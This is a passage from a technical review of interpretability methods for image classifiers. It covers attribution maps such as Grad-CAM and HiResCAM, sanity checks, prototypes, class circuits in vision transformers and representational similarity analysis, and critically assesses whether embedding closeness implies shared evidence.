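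This is some evidence that closeness in embedding space doesn't determine the attribution maps, but it has weaknesses. The researchers had first flattened both spaces with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in a plane, which can place points next to each other that were not neighbours before. The weighted embeddings are also built from the maps, so neighbours in that space have similar maps partly by design. And the neighbours are individual pictures, so the result doesn't directly concern distances between classes.

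### Overlap without shared evidence

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle of the frame, so maps for almost any two classes will overlap there. This probably contributed to the match Bilgiç and colleagues found between objects and the maps for classes absent from the image.

Coarse maps can also exaggerate overlap. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps of a ResNet have only 7 by 7 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The highest-scoring 5% of pixels cover an area of about two and a half cells. If a small bird's body and wing fall in the same cell, the maps can't separate them, and two classes that depend on different parts of the bird will seem to depend on the same region.

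Some methods also produce nearly the same map for every class. The best-known case is guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested it on photographs containing objects of several classes. After each map was converted to black and white, the maps for two classes in the same photograph agreed on almost every pixel. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) shows that guided backpropagation and two other methods produced very similar maps for a dog class, "bull mastiff", and a cat class, "tiger cat".

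A common check compares the maps for the classes that the network considers most and least likely. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) measures the similarity of the two maps and recommends a low value. Grad-CAM does well on this check, since *There and Back Again* (2020) found that its two maps were negatively correlated. But the test is easy to pass, because what raises the score of the most likely class will often lower the score of the least likely one. A method can pass it and still fail to distinguish the classes of interest here, which are close together.

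### The CASE test

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) used a harder test. For each photograph, the researchers drew one map for each of the network's top two predictions and calculated the overlap between the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50% on a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences from 50% by size and checks whether the negative ones outweigh the positive ones.

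The table shows the results for four networks trained on ImageNet. CASE, the researchers' own method, takes a class's gradient and removes the part shared with the classes that the network most often confuses with that class, much as Finer-CAM subtracts a similar class.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| AblationCAM | failed | passed | failed | failed |
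| LayerCAM | passed | passed | failed | failed |
| Grad-CAM++ | passed | passed | failed | passed |
| ScoreCAM | passed | passed | passed | failed |
| CASE | passed | passed | passed | passed |

Nearly all the failures had a reported p-value of 1, so the typical overlap was clearly above half.

Whether all the methods pass on DenseNet depends on which layer the maps come from. When Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the final normalisation layer, just before pooling, only CASE and ScoreCAM passed. They attribute the original result to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 channels were active per class in the final convolutional layer, compared with several hundred in the other networks. But in the standard DenseNet-201 that layer has only 32 channels, and the network combines them with many others before classifying. The low count therefore doesn't show that the features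 are sparse, and maps from the final convolutional layer leave out most of the evidence the network uses to classify.

Failing the test also may not mean that a method is faulty. The top two predictions are often closely related classes, such as the green lizard and the American chameleon in one of the article's examples. If the network uses the same parts of the picture for both, a correct method should produce overlapping maps. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) notes that, for class sensitivity in general, a low score can mean either that the maps are misleading or that the classifier never learned different features for the two classes. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for an airplane and a barbell should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle, but their test doesn't make that comparison because it always uses the top two classes.

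Passing is also less informative than it seems. A method that highlighted pixels at random would have an overlap of about 5% and pass easily. If an object fills a tenth of the image and both maps highlight random pixels within it, the expected overlap is 50%. CASE is designed to remove what confusable classes share, so its low overlap doesn't show that the network relies on different evidence for them.

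To check that the maps weren't random, Williamson and colleagues hid the 5% of pixels that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ResNet, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, and none of the other methods differed significantly from CASE. A method that separates the top two classes can thus do no better on this measure than one that doesn't. The results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen pixels, so it isn't clear how much confidence would have fallen whichever pixels were hidden.

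### Do the maps reflect the network?

All these comparisons assume that a map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. A useful map should change, because a random network has learned nothing. A second check compares maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were independent of the network's weights and training data. Such maps can still look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, much as an edge detector would.

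*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakens the earlier finding against guided backpropagation. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the randomisation check, as did the plain gradient. The outcome of such a check therefore depends partly on the pictures, because when a picture contains only one object, there is little else for a map to highlight.

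Grad-CAM passes the original checks, but Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found a different problem. They trained a version of VGG-16 in which the layers after the last feature maps receive nothing from the lower part of those maps, so the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels cannot affect the prediction. The correct label was still among the network's top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet test pictures.

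The model then received pictures with one object at the top and another in the unseen strip. Each map's score was the size of the part within the strip as a percentage of the size of the whole map, where size means the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map would score 0, and a completely even one about 49. On composites of real photographs, HiResCAM scored 0, ScoreCAM 19.9, Grad-CAM 22.7, Grad-CAM++ 28.8 and EigenCAM 51.7.

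Grad-CAM fails here because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 in both of its cells, but the class score depends only on the upper one. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, 1 and 0, to get a weight of 0.5, so it assigns 2 to each cell. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gets 4 and 0. This problem doesn't arise in the pooled design, where every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, but it can arise in networks with further layers after the feature maps, including the VGG-16 in the wildlife study. In those networks, the Grad-CAM maps for two classes could overlap in a place that neither class score depends on.

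### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black picture. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

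A model with one input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input an attribution of 1 for both. But a small increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for sufficiently rich classes of models, which include most neural networks, the attribution alone doesn't in general let someone predict which way a model will respond any better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, because it covers every model in the class, but they also report average-case failures in experiments with eight datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and that scoring groups of inputs together can avoid this.

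The scores for two classes are two functions of the same picture, so equal attributions don't guarantee that both scores depend on the picture in the same way, and unequal attributions don't rule it out. The theorem doesn't directly cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's final ReLU breaks completeness. It also doesn't apply to linear models, such as the final step of the pooled design, which computes class scores from feature maps. In that design, the uncertainty is about which pixels influenced a given cell.

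### Grad-CAM on transformers

Many current vision models are transformers, which process an image as a list of tokens, one for each patch, usually with an added class token from which the model computes its scores. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps, so anyone who applies it to a transformer has to choose what to use instead. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible attribution maps for one standard model, ViT-B/16, depending on the layer, the internal values used and their weighting.

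They drew many of these maps for a single photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Some last-layer maps were nearly blank because only the class token goes on to the classifier, so the patch tokens get no gradient. A single photograph can't show how often these differences occur, but the choice of map could clearly change an overlap score.

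Wall and colleagues also examined 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or related methods on transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did. Most used the maps only as illustrations, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis or evaluation. The papers came from a few major venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. If a paper doesn't specify how the method was adapted, readers can't tell whether an overlap comes from the network or from the way the researchers made the maps.

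### Why some maps can still be trusted

Some attribution maps may still be reliable. HiResCAM left the unseen strip blank, and several methods pass randomisation checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and found that its maps changed greatly. Passing such a check shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the map is correct.

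Masking experiments test more directly whether an attribution map is correct. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a common version, which removes the most-attributed regions step by step, then does the same with the least-attributed ones. If the map is accurate, the network's performance should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. On every dataset in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), masking the features that attribution methods ranked highest hurt performance more than masking the same number of features at random.

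Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that the leading methods on such tests search for important regions by masking them and measuring the change in the score. Their lead is partly circular, because they optimise something close to what the tests measure. But it also fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the question precisely, then query the model many times.

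For two classes, we can test whether hiding the evidence for one also lowers the score of the other. In the earlier example, the class vectors are $w_a = (1,0)$ and $w_b = (0.9, 0.436)$, the bird's body has the local feature $(2,0)$, and its wing has $(0,5)$. Suppose masking a cell sets its local feature to zero.

| | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Body masked | 0.00 | 1.09 |
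| Wing masked | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Hiding the body removes all the evidence for $a$ and 45% of the evidence for $b$. Hiding the wing affects only $b$. An overlap score is the same in both directions, so it can't show that all of the evidence for $a$ is shared but less than half of the evidence for $b$ is. Masking part of a real photograph also makes the picture unnatural, and the network may react to the mask itself. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video, therefore removes regions in two ways, by filling them with the clip's average or by dropping them from the input.

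### Controls for a sound comparison

The most important control is to measure the overlap for pairs of distant classes as well as near ones, on the same photographs and with the same method and threshold. Subtracting the average class vector before drawing the maps would remove the component that every class shares.

Some overlap comes from how the photographs are framed, and comparing the maps with a fixed central blob shows how much. *READ* includes controls of this kind, which ignore the clip's content, when it measures how concentrated attribution maps are. Maps from a network with random weights provide a second baseline. For masking, the equivalent is to mask a random region of the same size.

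Comparisons across photographs also need an upper reference point. Even two maps for "impala" on two impala photographs will differ, because the animals' poses and the lighting differ. If these maps overlap by 0.4 after part matching, then an overlap of 0.35 between impala and reedbuck maps is high, although it would look low without that reference point.

Researchers should fix the layer, the attribution method and the overlap measure before seeing the results, then report whether other reasonable choices give the same answer. The strongest test uses separate photographs of each class, with labelled parts or concepts, and masks the highlighted areas to check that they affect the scores.

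## What has been measured on classes, prototypes and circuits

The most direct test of whether closer classes share more evidence would check, across many pairs of classes in one network, whether attribution similarity falls as embedding distance rises. No published study seems to have done this, although it would be easy to miss one in a literature this large.

Computing the distances would take little computation, even for the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes. The main statistical problem is that the pairs aren't independent, because each class belongs to 999 of them. A single class with unusual photographs could shift hundreds of values at once, and an ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the significance of a correlation. The usual remedy is a Mantel test, which shuffles the class names in one of the two tables of values many times and counts how often the shuffled tables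 correlate as strongly as the real ones.

Several studies cover part of this test. Williamson and colleagues measured how much the maps for a network's top two predictions overlap, but not how close those classes are in embedding space. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) compares the similarities between classes inside a network with the network's confusions and with WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, but not with attribution maps. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) tries to explain why two classes are close. For each class, it picks the two training pictures whose embeddings are most and least similar to the other class's vector. A person then has to work out from these four pictures what the classes have in common. Bilgiç and colleagues correlated closeness with the total heat in attribution maps, but not with the location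 of that heat.

The other available measurements compare prototypes, photographs or circuits, and most of them stay within a single class.

### Nearby prototypes of the same bird species

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) came closest to the direct test in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They trained a ProtoPNet on the 200 bird species of CUB-200, with ten prototypes per species, and it classified 78.3% of the test pictures correctly. They then measured how much each prototype depends on contrast, saturation, hue, shape and texture.

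To do this, they altered the photographs in five ways. They reduced the contrast or the saturation, shifted the hue, bent the picture along a wave to disturb shapes, or smoothed it to remove fine texture. Write $g_{j,k}$ for the similarity score between prototype $j$ and its best-matching patch in picture $k$, and $\hat g_{i,j,k}$ for the score of the same patch after alteration $i$. The importance of that characteristic in that picture is the drop in the score:

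$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k}$$

If a prototype scores 3 on a blue bird and 1 after the bird turns purple, hue has an importance of 2. Nauta and colleagues averaged these drops over all the training pictures, giving more weight to pictures that matched the prototype well. This gives each prototype five importance scores. To make the scores comparable, the researchers adjusted the alterations until each moved the pictures' embeddings by the same average amount.

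Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which form 45 pairs, so there are 9,000 same-species pairs in total. The two prototypes were identical in 63 pairs and less than 0.15 apart in Euclidean distance in another 93. For every pair, the researchers measured the distance between the two prototypes' lists of importance scores, treating each list as a point. The lists were close together for most of the 93 near pairs, but not for the 9,000 pairs in general. A few near pairs had lists about 0.7 apart, and the researchers interpret these as prototypes that complement each other. They present the result as a histogram without a correlation coefficient, so it isn't clear how well the distance between prototypes predicts the distance between their lists beyond the 0.15 threshold.

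This supports the view that closeness and shared features go together, but the result is partly built into the method. A similarity score depends on the prototype only through its distance to the patch. By the triangle inequality, for any patch $z$ and prototypes $p$ and $q$,

$$\big|\,\lVert z-p\rVert - \lVert z-q\rVert\,\big| \le \lVert p-q\rVert$$

Two prototypes less than 0.15 apart are nearly the same distance from every patch, before and after any alteration, so their importance scores will tend to agree whatever the network has learned. Similarly, two nearly equal class vectors must give nearly equal maps on the same photograph.

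The exceptions may arise because the similarity score falls very steeply with distance when the distance is short. In this version of ProtoPNet, the score is $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $d$ is the squared distance. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, for example, a patch that coincides with one prototype scores 9.2 for it but only 3.8 for a prototype 0.15 away. A few very close matches could then make the two lists differ even if both prototypes respond to the same feature.

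The importance scores are also coarse. A high score for hue means that colour matters to the prototype but doesn't show which colour, so a red prototype and a blue one could have identical scores. It is also unclear how stable the scores are. Nauta and colleagues calculated them separately on the training and test pictures and concluded that the two sets of scores did not differ significantly, but they report tiny p-values, which would ordinarily indicate a significant difference.

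Their individual examples are more relevant to the wider question, because they compare a prototype with birds of other species. One prototype depended mainly on shape overall, yet some birds of other species matched it strongly because of their hue, texture or contrast. Another showed the feet of a web-footed bird but depended most on hue, and its best matches from another species had red feet without webbing. A third seemed to show a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds, because it responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye. In these cases, birds could be close to the same prototype without sharing the feature a person would have named. These examples don't show how common such cases are, because the researchers chose them.

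### Pictures of the same animal

*Gradient Similarity in Cnns A New Perspective on Class Concept Representation* compares whole pictures instead of prototypes. The study generated pictures of ten kinds of animal with Stable Diffusion and ran them through five pretrained ResNets of different depths. For every pair of pictures of the same kind of animal, it measured the cosine similarity between their feature maps in the last convolutional layer and the correlation between their Grad-CAM maps. It also compared their gradient weights, the numbers $\alpha^c_k$ by which Grad-CAM multiplies the feature maps.

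The last two columns of the table show how well an automatic grouping of the pictures (k-means clustering) recovered the ten animals. Both columns give the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one.

| Network | Feature maps, cosine | Grad-CAM maps, correlation | Gradient weights, cosine | Grouping by feature maps | Grouping by gradient weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
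| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

In ResNet-50, the feature maps had an average cosine of 0.84 and the Grad-CAM maps had an average correlation of 0.39. These figures are not directly comparable, because unrelated pictures would still have a positive cosine but a correlation near zero. The study reports no figures for pairs of different animals, which would have provided a baseline. Grad-CAM maps of different pictures also disagree when the animal stands in a different place, even if the network relies on its shell both times. The figures therefore don't establish that the network represents two snails alike while relying on different image features.

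Across the five networks, those with more similar feature maps tended to have less similar Grad-CAM maps (rank correlation −0.9). With only five networks, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The correlation is calculated across networks, so it does not show whether the closest pairs of pictures within a network have the most similar maps.

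The study also reports an average AUC of 0.44 to 0.50 for the Grad-CAM maps, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations. The usual version of AUC measures how well one map predicts the hottest places in another, and chance would give 0.5.

The study draws its main conclusion from the gradient weights. Because they were more alike within a class than the feature maps were, and grouped the pictures far better in four of the five networks, it suggests that gradients capture the concept of a class more consistently than embeddings do. But this follows largely from the way ResNets work. They have the pooled design, so the gradient weights are just the class vector divided by a constant, whatever the picture shows. The study computed the gradients for whichever class the network predicted, so any two pictures with the same predicted class have exactly the same gradient weights. If a network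 labels every snail picture "snail", k-means will group them perfectly, even if the network recognised half of them by the shell and half by wet leaves. (If the study took gradients of probabilities and not of the scores before the softmax, the weights would also depend on how probable the rival classes were.)

The cosine of 0.97 in ResNet-50 therefore mostly measures how consistently the network labelled the pictures. If different class vectors were at right angles, a cosine of 0.97 would mean that the network had given 97% of same-animal pairs the same label. The true share could be lower, since the network might label two pictures of dogs as two similar breeds.

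The study is a blog post, apparently submitted to the 2025 blog-post track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The track accepted 48 of 96 submissions after double-blind review, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. Whether this post was among them is unclear, so it is safest to treat its results as unreviewed.

### Several strategies for one class

Averages over a class can also hide distinct groups of pictures that the model recognises in different ways. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for such groups by clustering attribution maps. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.)

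They used layer-wise relevance propagation to draw a map for each picture of a class. This method traces the class score back to the pixels, much as Achtibat and colleagues' method does. They shrank the maps to the same size and grouped them by spectral clustering, which finds groups from the similarities between pairs of maps. A large gap between successive eigenvalues computed during the clustering indicates well-separated groups. A person then looks at each group to see what its maps have in common.

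The maps for the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, formed four groups. In one group, the maps marked the horse and its rider. In another, they marked wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. In the other two, they marked a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

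Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by editing the pictures given to the model, a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older type that isn't a deep network. Cutting out the tag made the model much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained further on the same collection focused on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed without the tag.

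However, the clustering revealed that the deep network used the padding around pictures to recognise some aeroplanes. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square ones, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. They had missed the network's use of the padding when they inspected the maps by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

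These findings make it harder to say that two classes share evidence. The horse class's centroid averages over all its pictures, whether the model recognised the horse by a rider, a hurdle or a tag. Another class could share only the hurdles, and the distance between the two centroids would not show this. The clusters come from the maps alone, so they don't show whether pictures recognised in different ways are also far apart in embedding space.

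The two groups with source tags also show that this method compares regions, not features. The classifier used the same tag in both, but the tag probably landed in different places once the researchers had made upright and wide maps the same shape. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a common formula for the similarity between two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

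$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose each map has a single hot cell with the value 1, and $\sigma = 1$. The similarity is 1 if the hot cells coincide and 0.37 if they don't, whether the maps mark the same tag in different positions or two different objects. The opposite error can also occur, because maps that mark the same place because of different features would fall into one group.

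The same reproducibility study applied the method to a case with a known answer, a collection of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two groups, which the study interprets as recognition by colour and recognition by shape. Colour could split the maps even if the network ignored it, because a red digit has no values in the green and blue channels. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) partly eases this concern, because its experiments with coloured digits showed a clear split in the models that had learned to use the artificial cue.

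### Connections shared between classes

There is some evidence about circuits for pairs of different classes. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for class circuits in two vision transformers, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and an open version of CLIP.

In these networks, each attention head and each processing block adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. Because the outputs are added, the path from any component to any later one can be treated as a separate connection, and its signal can be changed without altering the others. The researchers paired each photograph with a copy in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. They then went through the connections one by one, replacing the signal from the original with the signal from the copy. If this hardly affected the score for the class, they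 kept the replacement. The connections that still carried the original signal at the end formed the circuit.

Each search used 128 correctly classified pictures of one class. The researchers tested each circuit by checking whether the network still recognised the class when only the circuit's connections carried the original signal. ViT-B remained almost perfectly accurate with fewer than 10% of its connections.

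Żukowska and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard similarity, which is intersection over union computed on connections instead of map cells. In CLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared substantially more connections with each other than with the circuits for "revolver" or "tench", a fish. The revolver circuit overlapped most with the circuits for "rifle" and "assault rifle". They plot these similarities without printing the values, so the size of the gap is hard to state exactly.

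They ran 20 searches per class, each with a different sample of pictures, and the resulting circuits had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size would then share between 75% and 89% of their connections. Across classes, 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the searches for the same class. A Jaccard similarity of 0.6 between two related classes would therefore be about as high as the similarity between two searches for one class.

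The researchers attribute this variation to redundancy, meaning that the network can recognise a class through several partly overlapping circuits. Some of the variation comes from the search, because an early choice between two similar connections affects later choices. Circuits became more consistent as the sample grew from 8 pictures to 128. Related classes also overlapped strongly when the researchers compared only the connections found in every search, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the main pattern.

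This is the best evidence that similar classes share circuits, but "similar" here means related in meaning. Żukowska and colleagues did not measure embedding distances. Bersch and colleagues found that related classes are often close in the embedding spaces of ImageNet classifiers, but the neighbourhoods in CLIP's text embeddings were different. The method also excludes the background by design. The original and the copy have the same background, so a connection that carries only background information makes no difference and is left out of the circuit. The circuits would therefore not show that a network recognises two animals by the same dry grass.

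Two classes can also share a connection without sharing a feature. In ViT-B, a connection carries 768 numbers for each patch of the picture, so it could carry information about fur for one class and about metal for another. In a further experiment, the researchers searched for circuits that distinguish between two classes. Most of the connections in these circuits had also appeared in the separate circuits of both classes. Pooling many searches makes it easier for a connection to count as shared, but the result still suggests that much of the information that distinguishes two classes travels along connections they share.

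Żukowska and colleagues also came close to testing whether switching off one class's circuit lowers another class's score. They used a benchmark that adds words for dangerous things, such as weapons, to the captions of ordinary photographs. CLIP wrongly ranked such a caption among the best matches for 11.68% of the photographs. They then suppressed the weapon-related signal along the connections of one weapon circuit at a time. The rate fell to 5.15% with the assault rifle circuit, 5.69% with the revolver circuit and 4.86% with the rifle circuit. With random sets of connections of the same size, it fell only to about 9%.

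The three weapon circuits had nearly the same effect, as one would expect if they overlap. But the benchmark combines all the dangerous captions, so it doesn't show whether suppressing the revolver circuit lowers the score for "rifle". Comparing the weapon circuits with the circuit of an unrelated class, such as corgi, would also be more informative than comparing them with random connections, because any class circuit may contain connections that the network needs for every class.

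### Regions, features and circuits compared

The table groups these results by type of evidence and by the pairs compared. It includes the two earlier studies of attribution maps for different classes.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Pairs compared | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | Features (five broad characteristics) | Prototypes within a class | Measured |
| *Gradient Similarity in Cnns A New Perspective on Class Concept Representation* | Regions | Pictures within a class | Cosine, reported only as an average |
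| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Regions | Pictures within a class | Not used |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Circuits | Searches within a class, and different classes | Not measured |
| Williamson and colleagues | Regions | Top two classes on one photograph | Not measured |
| Bilgiç and colleagues | Total heat, not its location | Present and absent classes on one photograph | Measured between text embeddings |

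None of these studies compares different classes on both the distance between them and where, or by what features, the network recognises them. The circuit study could be extended to fill part of this gap with little work, since it already includes circuits for several breeds of dog, several weapons and a range of unrelated objects. The extension would calculate the distances between their class vectors and check whether they predict circuit overlap. Repeating the check among the dog breeds alone would rule out a broad division between animals and objects as the explanation.

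## What embedding geometry is evidence for

A network's representational geometry is the full set of distances between its embeddings, and the distance between two classes is one of them. If the full set doesn't determine which features the network uses, a single distance can't either. Researchers have studied representational geometry closely, mainly to find out whether two networks, or a network and a brain, work in the same way.

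### Comparing two tables of distances

Their usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described in 2008. One shows the same pictures to both systems, computes the distance between every pair of pictures within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(d_X(i,j),\; d_Y(i,j)\big)$$

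The systems can have different numbers of units, because only the distances enter the comparison.

Suppose one network embeds each picture as a single number, the amount of fur in it, and another embeds it as the amount of grass. A photograph of a dog scores 9 for fur and 5 for grass, one of a cow scores 7 and 4, and one of a car scores 0 for both.

| Pair | Distance in the fur network | Distance in the grass network |
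|---|---|---|
| Dog and cow | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 9 | 5 |
| Cow and car | 7 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.999, and the rank correlation is exactly 1. By RSA, the networks are nearly identical, although they share no features. Three pictures are far too few for a real comparison, since three distances in random order would have the same ranking one time in six. A small change in the pictures can also lower the score sharply. If the cow stands on slightly more grass than the dog (5 against 4), the second column becomes 1, 4 and 5, and the Pearson correlation falls to 0.87 and the rank correlation to 0.5.

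A distance matrix also leaves out what individual units do, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes. Rotating all of a network's embeddings around the origin changes the response of almost every unit but none of the distances. This makes it possible to compare a network with a brain, but the matrix can't show which units account for the distances.

### What similar distances guarantee

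Similar distances between embeddings do guarantee something about the information one can extract from two networks. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives this guarantee for linear readouts. Let $X$ be a matrix whose rows are one network's embeddings of $M$ pictures, shifted so that each column averages zero. A linear readout multiplies each embedding by a list of weights $w$ to approximate a target $z$, such as 1 for animals and −1 for everything else. The best weights, $w^*$, align the readout with the target as closely as a penalty on large weights allows. A second network, with embeddings $Y$, has its own best weights $v^*$ for the same target.

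Harvey and colleagues measure how well the two readouts agree, then average over random targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between pictures. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle = \mathrm{Tr}[K_X K_Y], \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{Mb}XX^\top$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the penalty, and $K_X$ is the table of dot products between the pictures' embeddings, up to a scale set by $b$. The right-hand side multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds the results. For centred embeddings, the dot products and the distances determine each other, so two networks with the same geometry support the same readouts.

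Dividing by the size of each table gives linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. For the fur and grass networks it is 0.9995. Predicting "animal or not" from either network's embeddings gives almost the same answers on those three photographs.

The resulting measure depends on the kind of penalty. Penalising the weights leads to CKA, which emphasises directions in which the embeddings vary a lot, so the simple features that often dominate a network's embeddings also dominate CKA. Penalising the size of the readout itself leads to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which treats all directions equally. Stretching an axis can change CKA but not CCA, so CCA is the safer choice for comparing networks that make identical predictions but whose embeddings differ by such a stretch.

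The guarantee covers only an average over random targets, most of which are labellings of no practical interest. A high average can hide an important target that the two networks handle differently, though Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst cases. They derive the result for linear regression and leave classifiers to later work. Information that can be read from an embedding may also play no part in the network's decision. For example, an embedding might reveal which camera took the photograph even if no class vector uses that information.

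### Similar distances from different features

The fur and grass networks are invented, but in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) trained real networks with the same problem. They first measured the distances between the ten CIFAR-10 object classes in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that classified them. They then searched for ten positions in the picture plane, one for each class, whose distances from one another had a correlation above 0.90 with the distances between the classes. Finally, they added one pixel to every training picture, at the position assigned to its class, and trained a second network on the altered pictures.

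The second network learned to rely on the pixel. Its classification was perfect on pictures with the pixel and little better than chance on pictures without it, while the pixel made no difference to the first network. Yet on pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or negatively related to the first network's distances.

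The low RSA score on pictures without the pixel is evidence against the possibility that the second network kept the ordinary features in its last convolutional layer and relied on the pixel only in its final classifier. That was plausible because both networks had started from the same ImageNet weights, but the ordinary features would have produced similar distances on those pictures too.

The choice of test pictures is a weaker point. The scores come from 50 pictures, the five in each class whose responses were closest to the class average. This selection makes the distances between classes stand out and probably raises the scores. The researchers say they chose these pictures because responses vary widely within a CIFAR-10 class.

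The experiment also placed the pixels according to the first network's distances, which would not happen in a natural dataset. To answer this objection, Dujmović and colleagues used pictures of faces, bodies and objects from earlier studies that compared networks with the human brain. They placed the pixels by hand to follow the hierarchy of the categories, so that pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were close together. A network trained on these pixels matched the geometry of the human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, as well as a network trained on the ordinary pictures did. The match was significantly lower when the pixels were placed at random.

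This result is more worrying because many properties follow such a hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an airplane in shape, colour, texture and probably background. A network could use any one of these and produce roughly the same table of distances. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are "not just possible but also probable". That goes further than their evidence, since they concede they can't tell whether such confounds explain the scores in existing studies.

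### How the choice of pictures changes the score

A simple calculation in the same study shows why the pictures matter so much. One system measures how far apart two inputs are by a function of their Euclidean distance, and the other by the angle between them. The first dataset has two clusters, centred at $(1,8)$ and $(8,1)$, and the second has two centred at $(1,1)$ and $(8,8)$.

| Cluster centres | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
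|---|---|---|
| $(1,8)$ and $(8,1)$ | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| $(1,1)$ and $(8,8)$ | 9.9 | 1.00 |

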